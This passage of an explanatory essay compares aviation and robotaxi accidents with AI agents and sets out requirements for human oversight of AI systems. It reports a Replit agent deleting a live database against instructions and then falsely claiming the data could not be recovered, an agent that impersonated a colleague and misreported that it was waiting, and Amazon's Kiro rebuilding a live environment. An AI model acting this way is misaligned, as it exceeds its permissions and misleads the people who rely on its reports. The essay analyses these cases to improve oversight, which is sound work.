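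After landing, the captain told an engineer about several of the alerts, but nobody recorded the shaking column or the use of the cutout switches, according to Indonesia's final report. The next morning, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft with the same fault. They asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS, but then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times, and each time the crew trimmed it back up. The last few corrections were too small, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

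The FAA then told MAX pilots to use the cutout switches if this happened. On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa, its left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one's. After MCAS activated twice, the crew discussed the switches, and the recorded data suggest they used them. This stopped MCAS but disconnected the electric trim while the stabiliser was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back on the column. About half a minute before the crash, someone apparently turned the switches back on. The crew made two brief nose-up corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

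The Ethiopian crew had found the right remedy, but it also disabled the motor they needed to undo what MCAS had done. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS and the false sensor data. The NTSB and France's BEA agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but objected that the report included too little about the crew, who had left the engines at high power. The resulting speed made the stabiliser much harder to move with the hand wheel. This criticism is fair, but the crew were handling a stall warning, conflicting displays and a nose-down aircraft at the same time.

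### Relying on the pilots to catch it

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. In its safety assessment, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it without exceptional skill, retrim at once to remove the extra control force, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", which meant a heavier workload or reduced control but not the loss of the aircraft.

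Boeing's pilots had tested the hazard in a simulator, but only by making the stabiliser move. The tests left out the shaking control column and the speed and altitude alerts that a false sensor reading would also cause. According to HeraldNet, Dana Schulze, who headed aviation safety at the NTSB, said that Boeing had never tried out this combination in the simulator. The airline crews therefore had to recognise the stabiliser's movement among several other symptoms, which the test pilots had not had to do.

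A simple formula shows how much the assessment depended on the pilots:

chance of a crash per flight hour = chance of the fault per flight hour × chance that the crew fail to counter it

Aircraft designers commonly use a scale on which a major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. If MCAS activated falsely as often as the major rating permitted, keeping crashes to one in a billion hours would require crews to fail no more than once in 10,000 activations. Three crews are known to have faced the fault, and two lost their aircraft. Three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but if the true rate were one in 10,000, the chance of at least two failures among three independent crews would be about three in 100 million.

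Swain and Guttmann's nuclear handbook assumes that a control-room crew will not diagnose anything in the first minute. In 2020, a congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

Boeing's assumptions were partly right, since all three crews countered the first nose-down movement roughly as it expected. But MCAS kept repeating the movement, and pilots who keep correcting the same symptom may not stop to ask what is causing it.

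*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart et al., 2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, blames business pressure for Boeing's neglect of safety work on MCAS. Boeing had argued to regulators that the system's record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, though the MAX version differed in important ways. The pressure explains why nobody looked harder at the assumptions, but the guidance permitted them, so a company under less pressure could have made them too.

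### What changed in certification

Boeing redesigned MCAS before the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

The way manufacturers assess pilots has changed more slowly. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert a fault could set off, to develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and to require displays that show crews which action comes first. In AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt says both crews did not respond as Boeing and the FAA had expected.

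In December 2020, Congress passed a law calling for realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. Two months later, the FAA was only starting to review research on the subject (FAA, 2021). A working group of aircraft manufacturers sorted the recommendations made after the accidents into twelve topics, including assumptions about crews and their response time (GAMA, 2023). The guidance that the NTSB had examined dated from 1988, and the FAA replaced it with *System Design and Analysis* (2024) almost five years after the NTSB made its recommendations. Seven years after the Lion Air crash, the industry was still working out which pilots should take part in human factors tests, the subject of GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025).

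Software that switches itself off when its sensors disagree also has a drawback. On Air France 447, the computers correctly rejected the false speeds and disconnected the autopilot, leaving a startled crew to fly by hand at an altitude where they had no practice doing so. MCAS instead kept acting on false data. Switching MCAS off is the better choice because the aircraft then handles only slightly differently, but losing an autopilot in a storm is a bigger problem.

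### The robotaxi that pulled over

A Cruise robotaxi with no one in the driver's seat hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hired a law firm to investigate its conduct and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to analyse the collision. Cruise released both reports, with parts of the technical analysis blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

The woman was crossing against a pedestrian signal and had stopped in the lane next to the robotaxi's. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there, knocking her into the robotaxi's path, and fled. The table follows Exponent's timeline, with one detail from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a critique by a vehicle safety specialist.

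| Seconds from the robotaxi's first contact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She landed in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's computer ordered it to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hit her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | It stopped |
| 1.83 | It began to move again, with her trapped underneath |
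| 3.8 | A wheel slipped because her body was resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggered a stop |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The software would keep the car where it was after a frontal impact with a person, but would pull it over to the edge of the road after a side impact, which it classified as less severe. It determined where the car had been hit from the position of nearby objects just before contact. The woman was lying so low and so close that the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact.

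The car was already in the outermost lane, which should have been good enough. But its digital map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and moved the car on.

The software's decisive mistake was misjudging where the woman was. Its failure to identify her consistently as a pedestrian did not cause the dragging, because after a collision it treated any object that was not a vehicle as if it might be a person. Her legs were visible to one of the car's cameras throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not connect them with the impact. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

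#### Disagreement about the first impact

Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting her. It calculated that the car could have avoided her completely only by starting to brake the moment she landed in its lane. Koopman argues that the danger was apparent earlier. The software had tracked her as she stopped in front of the Nissan and had predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would cross the car's path. He also points out that the car had more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be clear in time.

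Koopman's argument about the car's design is more persuasive than his comparison with human drivers, because Exponent accepted that some drivers would have reacted to the first collision but doubted that they could have stopped in time. Koopman also advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, since the company wanted to regain public trust. That makes Exponent's findings against the car more credible.

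Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. Apart from the error in the map data, each part worked as specified, but the specification did not cover a person lying under the bumper. Accidents like this support Kroll and colleagues' argument that testing individual components cannot establish that a whole system is safe.

#### The people behind the car

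Cruise's staff also misread the event. According to notes of a later interview, one remote operator saw the woman flung onto the car and heard the bumps, but the remote team described the accident as a "minor collision". The company raised the accident to its most serious category two hours later. Senior staff concentrated on correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the first impact, and just after midnight the communications team drafted a statement saying the robotaxi had stopped immediately after hitting her. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer told colleagues that the car had dragged her. The remote team's first impression lasted far longer than the software's, but by then it could not injure her further.

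#### One mistake in 950 vehicles

Cruise acknowledged in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that all 950 units of its driverless software had the same defect. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year (an invented figure), they would cover 47.5 million miles, and such a collision would happen between about once every two years and five times a year.

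A human driver who believed in always pulling over after a crash would endanger people with one car, while the same mistake in shared software could endanger people with every car in a fleet. But a software update can also correct the whole fleet at once. Cruise said that with its new software, the car would have stayed still.

Stopping in the road can also cause problems. Cruise's cars had been criticized for blocking traffic and obstructing emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this may have encouraged the company to make them clear the road. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. In this case they could have connected within a few seconds, though they would still have had to work out where the pedestrian was.

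### AI agents with access to live systems

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as running commands or changing files. Some companies let agents maintain software, so the agents can also damage it. Unlike MCAS, which could do only one thing, an agent can try almost any remedy its permissions allow.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He reported that it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to make no changes. In its chat replies, the agent wrote that it had panicked after some queries returned no data, and that the deletion could not be reversed. Lemkin tried to restore the data anyway and succeeded.

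Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He announced a separation between test and live databases, and a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them. The agent's talk of panic is not good evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what produced the action. The agent's false statement about restoring the data is more informative, because if Lemkin had believed it, he might have abandoned data he could still recover.

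In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes the previous December. According to the report, the agent deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and a service was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, because someone had given Kiro wider access than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected only a cost-reporting service in one region and denied a second outage the newspaper had described. It also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

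The two accounts conflict less than the argument suggests, since a user can mistakenly give an agent too much access and the agent can then choose the wrong remedy. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal way to repair a test system, but it interrupts the service on a live one. Without a published technical investigation, outsiders cannot tell whether the agent misdiagnosed a fault or applied a standard remedy in the wrong place. Engineers make the same kind of mistake, as they did at Knight Capital.

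#### Ninety-five failed runs

Single incidents cannot show whether agents use contrary evidence. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined this in recordings of 95 failed tasks by six multi-agent systems. They looked for where each error began, any evidence against it and any attempt to correct it.

The typical error began 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the task failed, but in 88 per cent of those, or about 60 of the 95 runs, no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 31 per cent, but no response removed the faulty information or plan.

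In another recording, an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Its behavior resembles the "this and nothing else" form of fixation.

Restoring an agent to its state before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the error was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo what it has done elsewhere, such as sending a message or making a payment.

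Wang and colleagues chose only failed runs, so their figures, like accident files, cannot show how often agents fail or how often they correct themselves. Most of the tasks were research questions, not repairs to live systems. A language model classified the records and rated its confidence as high in only 38 of the 95. The recordings came from existing collections, so newer agents may do better. There still seem to be few measurements of how often agents make a live system worse while repairing it.

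### Automatic protections that work

Automatic emergency braking is one of the best-measured cases in which software intervenes well. It applies a car's brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision ahead. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without such systems. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle in front 27 per cent less often than similar cars without the system, and cars that could also brake by themselves did so 50 per cent less often.

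The difference between those figures roughly measures how much automatic braking adds to the warning. Many drivers presumably ignored the warning, or understood it but braked too late. The comparison includes cars that had no crash, so it avoids the main weakness of accident files. However, people who buy cars with automatic braking may drive differently. The study also found that other vehicles rear-ended the cars with both functions 20 per cent more often.

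Even the Cruise robotaxi had a protection that helped. The software allowed the car to travel up to 100 feet while pulling over, but a monitor that compared its wheel speeds stopped it after about 20. The monitor responded to a sign that the car was not moving properly, much as a symptom-based procedure would, without identifying the woman or correcting the diagnosis of a side impact.

A more complex protection can have more ways to fail. In 2008, flight computers on a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pushed its nose down sharply after their filters failed to reject false angle-of-attack data from one of three units. More than 100 people were injured. Australian investigators found no other case of this failure in over 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft. The A330 compared data from several sources and still acted on false data, so comparing sensors, as the redesigned MCAS does, reduces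 the risk from a false reading but does not remove it.

### How the mistakes differ

Software's speed helps only when its diagnosis is right. The robotaxi moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before anyone could have intervened. The Merlin crew took more than a minute to act harmfully, which left time for someone to object.

People can also notice that something is odd without knowing what it means, as Klein's fire lieutenant did when he ordered his crew out of the house. MCAS had no such check. A pilot who had to correct a colleague 20 times would expect the colleague to ask why, but MCAS just paused for five seconds after each correction. Designers can build in a check, such as making software stop after a person has overruled it twice, but they have to think of it beforehand. Language-model agents can in principle recognise situations that nobody programmed them for, yet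 in most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, contrary evidence made no difference.

People have often ignored contrary evidence too, so this is a difference of degree. Software has its clearest advantage in emergencies that are over before a person can respond, provided it can measure the danger directly and a mistaken action does little harm. Emergency braking usually meets both conditions, since needless braking is seldom as bad as the crash it is meant to prevent. MCAS met neither, because it relied on one sensor and could repeat its action until the crew lost control. The pull-over also failed both conditions. The software inferred the point of impact from incomplete tracking, and a mistake could injure someone, whereas staying still would at worst have blocked a lane.

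## Designing human oversight of AI systems

Companies appoint people to oversee AI systems that do slower or riskier work than automatic emergency braking, which needs no supervisor. Such work includes reading medical scans, ranking job applicants and changing live software. An overseer can accept the system's output, correct it or halt the system, and any of these can be the wrong choice. The Merlin crew and Knight Capital's engineers had the authority to intervene, but they could not tell in time that intervening would do harm.

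### What an overseer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. It judges oversight by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so a person who merely signs off on outputs does not count as effective. Its twenty authors, who work in computing, psychology, law and related fields, developed the framework from a 2025 seminar. The table pairs the framework's five preconditions with accidents described earlier.

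| Precondition | What the designer has to ask | An accident in which it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Can the overseer get the relevant reading in time? | Three Mile Island had no gauge for the water level in the core |
| The overseer detects it | Will a busy person notice it? | At Kegworth, the vibration pointer was small and nothing flashed |
| The overseer interprets it correctly | Does the person know what it implies? | At Three Mile Island, operators took a full pressurizer to mean a full loop |
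| The overseer is able to act | Does the person have the skill, authority and willingness? | Neither co-pilot of Air France 447 had trained to fly by hand at high altitude |
| An intervention is feasible | Is there an action that will work in the time left? | In Spain, the gas plant that could have helped needed an hour and a half to start |

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three aims for human oversight, from least to most demanding. The first is for a person to take over when the system fails. The second is for the person to spot errors and override them. The third is for the person and the system to do better together than either would alone, which means the person must also not override correct outputs. Only the third aim fully accounts for the harm that overseers can cause.

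Much useful oversight happens slowly. In the framework's example of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist corrects a single report, a safety officer tracks the error rate over weeks, and a committee can restrict the software to certain patients. The officer and the committee have time to diagnose a problem even when the radiologist does not.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The template can therefore prompt useful questions, but they have not shown that it reduces harm, because they filled it in themselves and did not measure outcomes. They also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting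 agents.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many systems used in employment, education, credit and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. The European Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

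- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

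For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives both dates). A transitional rule for systems intended for public authorities runs until August 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's chart *EU AI Act Timeline 2026* (2026).

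#### What the article leaves open

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the AI Act names, though overseers are subject to others, including the tendency to defend a first explanation. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, where workload and working practices also affect it. A separate article requires deployers to choose competent overseers, but not to prevent overreliance. Laux and Ruschemeier add that a breach would be hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased overseer would have concluded.

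Making overseers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy for it, because they still have to work out whether the output on the screen is wrong.

Article 14 also does not specify how quickly an overseer must be able to understand a problem, define a safe state, or require anyone to count interventions that did harm. A provider could supply a manual, a warning about bias and a stop button, and assume people will use them correctly, much as Boeing assumed pilots would recognise a false MCAS activation.

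Some of this vagueness is justified because one article has to cover both insulin pumps and software that ranks job applicants. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but European and international bodies were still writing them when *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) appeared. Laux and Ruschemeier want those standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI and hold deployers responsible as well as providers.

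### Pathologists and a fallible adviser

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI advice sways experts. The 28 participants, 25 of them qualified pathologists, routinely worked with tissue samples. They estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. For one common method, the minimum is 25 per cent.

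Each participant judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an estimate from an AI system. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers used real estimates from a working AI system, which were highly accurate for about half the images and substantially wrong for the rest.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
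| Average error when working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI advice | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct judgements overturned after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Weight given to the participant's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight given to the AI estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

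The AI's advice reduced the average error. But 67 times, participants moved their estimate across the 25 per cent threshold to agree with the AI, and 38 of those changes were wrong. Both results are possible because small improvements on many images lower the average error, but the laboratory's decision about whether a sample is adequate changes only when an estimate crosses the threshold.

Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7 per cent. That rate covers all 560 assisted judgements, including those in which the AI was right, so the rate among those in which it was wrong must have been higher. But no group repeated the task without AI, and some participants might have changed their minds without it.

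Most of the influence was subtler than simple obedience. Researchers measure anchoring, the pull of a number that someone has just seen, with this ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20 per cent, the AI gives 40, and the pathologist settles on 30. The weight given to the AI's advice is the 10-point shift divided by the 20-point gap, or 0.5, which is close to the average in the study. Averaging the two estimates is sensible when they are equally good, but here it moves the sample from below the threshold to above it, although the pathologist never accepted the AI's answer. Pathologists in the study gave less weight to poor advice, but it still influenced their estimates.

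Time pressure did not make wrong reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make them larger. This finding is tentative because each condition had only 19 cases. More experienced participants relied less on the AI, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more.

The participants had at least formed their own view of each image before seeing the machine's answer, whereas an overseer who sees that answer first has no earlier view to return to.

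### How people review agents

An AI agent produces a long series of actions instead of one answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way companies design agents weakens people's ability to oversee them. The user is trying to get a job done while judging whether each step is safe. The agent generates plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly asks for approval, so the user stops looking closely. The user also practises the underlying work less and becomes worse at judging it, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

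Careless approvals could create a feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the next version on them, the training will favour agents whose plans are easy to skim, which makes careless approval more likely.

This is a position paper, and the evidence for its steps is uneven. Research on automation bias and loss of awareness goes back decades, but some of the newer evidence comes from programmers' own accounts and early experiments, and nobody has measured the whole loop. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. The distinction is fair, but users could still adapt, and they do change how they supervise agents.

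Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the figure as a sign that users can start approving requests out of habit.

An approval rate is not enough to tell whether a reviewer is catching dangerous requests. Suppose 20 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves 98 per cent of requests, and one who approves everything without looking approves 100 per cent. A reviewer who rejects 30 harmless requests and approves all 20 dangerous ones has an approval rate of 97 per cent, only one percentage point below the perfect reviewer's.

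Anthropic has responded by making "auto mode" the default on several plans. This mode lets the agent work longer without asking, and Anthropic claims it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when agents run longer, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. But the claim is plausible if the reviewers in the comparison had mostly stopped reading the requests.

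An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A secondary summary, jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, puts the share for the most experienced users at over 40 per cent and says their rate of interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. Experienced users seem to watch the agent and occasionally interrupt it instead of routinely approving its actions, which may be a better use of their attention. They may also attempt harder tasks, which give them more reason to interrupt. The figures do not show whether the interruptions helped.

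### Eight design requirements

The accidents and experiments suggest eight requirements for designing oversight. Each has drawbacks, and few organisations will be able to meet all eight fully.

#### Show the actual state, not the command

The relief-valve lamp at Three Mile Island showed only the signal sent to the valve. Similarly, an agent's message that it has finished a task shows only what the agent attempted or was supposed to do. The software around an agent can also mislead operators. Wang and colleagues found that in 25 of 58 failed runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

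A better display directly shows the state of whatever the agent was meant to change, such as the number of records in the database or the payment in the bank's ledger. This requires building and maintaining extra checks, which can themselves fail, and frequent checks slow down a busy database.

#### Reveal when automation is compensating

The autopilot of the China Airlines 747 turned the control wheel further and further without drawing attention to it. Agents also work around trouble, for example by repeating a failed step or switching sources when the first is unavailable. The overseer sees steady progress until the workaround stops working. A display can show how many retries and substitutions each agent has made, and how close it is to a limit.

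Some retries are normal, so designers have to find out how many a healthy run produces before they can interpret the count. If they set the alarm threshold too low, operators will face alarm floods like those at Milford Haven.

#### Make the first response reversible

An overseer who acts on a first explanation should be able to undo the action if the explanation turns out to be wrong. Pausing an agent, holding its outgoing e-mails for ten minutes and making files read-only can all be undone, but deleting and rebuilding cannot.

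Restoring an agent to an earlier state is not always reliable. Wang and colleagues cite research in which restored agents repeated actions they had already completed, including payments. Ordinary software can mark each request so that the recipient rejects duplicates, but an agent may word the repeated request differently, so the mark may no longer match. Reversibility also requires storage, and holding actions back slows the work even when nothing is wrong.

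#### Build a safe state before relying on a stop button

A stop button is useful only if the stopped system is safe. A person with type 1 diabetes needs some insulin all the time, so a preset background dose is a better fallback for an automated insulin device than stopping. A remotely supervised ship in a busy channel is still a hazard with its engines off. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of such ships and reports that unsafe human actions cluster in emergencies and in the handover from automation to a person, which is when someone would use the button.

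Designers have to build the fallback, test it and keep it working, even though it may rarely run. It can also be wrong for a situation they did not foresee, as it was when the Cruise robotaxi pulled over.

#### Compare the time needed with the time available

Human intervention is realistic only if this holds:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is permanent

Suppose one person supervises 40 agents, each of which needs a decision every ten minutes, and understanding a request takes two minutes. That creates 80 minutes of work every ten minutes. Even when nothing has gone wrong, the company needs at least eight supervisors or has to cut the number of decisions by seven-eighths.

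*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) analyses an imaginary AI system that suggests where to fit an unplanned landing into an airport's schedule. Controllers who cannot understand the suggestions in time may learn to ignore them, including the good ones, or may follow them blindly. Either way, the controllers are in charge but are not really checking the suggestions.

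When operators would not have enough time to respond to a failure, the designer has to slow the system down, restrict what it may do or protect it automatically. Nuclear designers use grace periods to give operators more time. A company that builds a similar delay into its AI agents loses some of the speed it bought them for.

#### Bring in a reviewer who has not seen the first diagnosis

At Three Mile Island, no one closed the block valve until people arrived for the next shift. The pathology experiment shows why a second reviewer should form an opinion before hearing the first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that a single overseer likewise record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation. The rule on biometric matches also requires two people to confirm a match separately.

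Software could do some of this reviewing. Most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined contained contrary evidence that no agent acted on. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but none mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. From the records, they estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence would have reached about three-quarters of the errors. They did not rerun the tasks with such a judge.

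A second reviewer takes up an expert's time and delays the response. The hiring example also shows that two overseers can be less careful than one if each relies on the other.

#### Rehearse unfamiliar failures

Pilots in Casner's study handled expected emergencies well and unexpected ones badly, so an overseer who has only watched a demonstration of a stop button has had little practice. Exercises should vary the first symptom and include false alarms and cases where the right response is to leave the system alone. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, and having people regularly do the underlying task without AI so that they can still judge the agent's work.

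Drills with planted errors take time from productive work. A planted error can do real damage if a reviewer misses it and nothing removes it afterwards. Bainbridge's objection that nobody can rehearse an unanticipated failure also applies.

#### Measure harmful interventions as well as missed ones

An organisation that records only the faults its overseers missed will push them to intervene more. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agent runs are faulty. An overseer catches eight, preventing 50 units of loss each time, but also halts 5 per cent of the 990 healthy runs, losing 5 units each time.

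net benefit = 8 × 50 − (0.05 × 990) × 5 = 400 − 247.5 = 152.5

If each wrongful halt costs 10 units instead of 5, the net benefit falls to −95, and the company would be better off without this overseer, even though he or she catches 80 per cent of the faults.

Counting harmful interventions requires judging what would have happened without them. Accident investigators can rarely do this, but software engineers can sometimes continue a halted task on a copy of the system and see how it ends. Detailed records of overseers' decisions are also a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use them to rate staff, overseers may start trying to improve their figures.

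### A data migration goes wrong

An invented example shows how the requirements affect a decision. A supervisor oversees 40 agents that are moving two million orders from a company's old database to a new one. The agents work in four groups of ten, with one group for each region. Each agent copies a batch of orders, then switches the customers in that batch to the new database. The agents also run a program that keeps both databases up to date by copying new changes between them.

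Halfway through, the agents have reported copying 1,000,000 orders, but the new database's counter shows 997,500, and the gap is growing. The third group has been retrying failed steps more often than the other groups. The supervisor can think of three explanations: the counter is running late (60 per cent likely), the third group is losing orders (30 per cent), or all four groups are losing orders because their shared instructions are wrong (10 per cent).

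A check will take ten minutes. Meanwhile the supervisor can do one of four things:

- let the agents continue;
- stop everything at once, which leaves 40 half-written batches and also ends the program that keeps the databases up to date;
- pause, so that each agent finishes its batch and takes no more, while that program keeps running;
- isolate the third group by withdrawing its access, while the others continue.

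The table gives the resulting repair work in hours.

| Action | Late counter | Third group losing orders | All groups losing orders | Expected repair work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 20 | 80 | 14 |
| Stop | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Pause | 2 | 4 | 10 | 3.4 |
| Isolate the third group | 3 | 3 | 63 | 9 |

The last column is the sum of each row's figures, each multiplied by the probability of its explanation. For the pause, this is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.4. Pausing is the best choice because it does little harm under any of the explanations, as the Merlin's running landing would have. Stopping is the worst choice, although it looks the most cautious.

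The ranking depends on how engineers built the migration. Suppose the agents delete each original order after copying it, so that a lost order takes 30 times as long to repair. Finishing the current batches then destroys more data, and the expected loss from a pause rises to 44 hours. The immediate stop, still at 30 hours, becomes the best choice. If the engineers keep the originals until someone has checked the copies, the supervisor can use the gentler response. If they also move the program that synchronises the databases out of the agents' control, a stop no longer interrupts it and the expected loss from stopping is much smaller.

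The pause also lets the supervisor test the two explanations by watching whether the gap closes. If the counter was late, it should catch up within a few minutes, and if orders are missing, the gap will remain. In either case, the gap will probably stop growing once the agents stop copying, but a supervisor who already blames the third group could take this as confirmation, as the Kegworth pilots did when the shuddering stopped.

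To find out which group is responsible, the supervisor can compare a random sample of orders directly in both databases without asking the agents. If the third group lost all 2,500 orders, that is 1 per cent of the 250,000 it copied. The chance of finding at least one missing order in a sample of 200 is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A sample of 500 raises it to more than 99 per cent. The supervisor should also sample the other groups, because otherwise the check can only confirm the first suspicion. A colleague who sees the counts but not the supervisor's theory might think of a fourth explanation, such as duplicate orders that the new database correctly rejected.

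A pause works only if the agents obey it. If the database's own log shows them still starting new batches, the supervisor has to withdraw their access from outside. Before restarting the agents, someone has to check which batches are complete, because a restarted agent may copy an order twice or send a customer a second confirmation.

### Where the comparison with plants and aircraft weakens

Reactor operators can calculate how far the water is from boiling because physicists agree on how water behaves, but engineers have no comparable calculation for how far a language model is from a serious mistake. They can still apply symptom-based rules to the task, since the two databases must contain the same orders whatever happened inside the agents. These rules are harder to apply to work with no exact answer, such as a legal summary.

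An AI system's behaviour can also change more quickly than a machine's. Its developer may release a new version, or its accuracy may decline as the data it receives changes, which Gaube and colleagues call model drift. The Kegworth commander's distrust of vibration gauges was out of date on his new aircraft, and overseers of AI may face the same problem every few months. Each change makes their experience and any earlier measurements of their performance less reliable.

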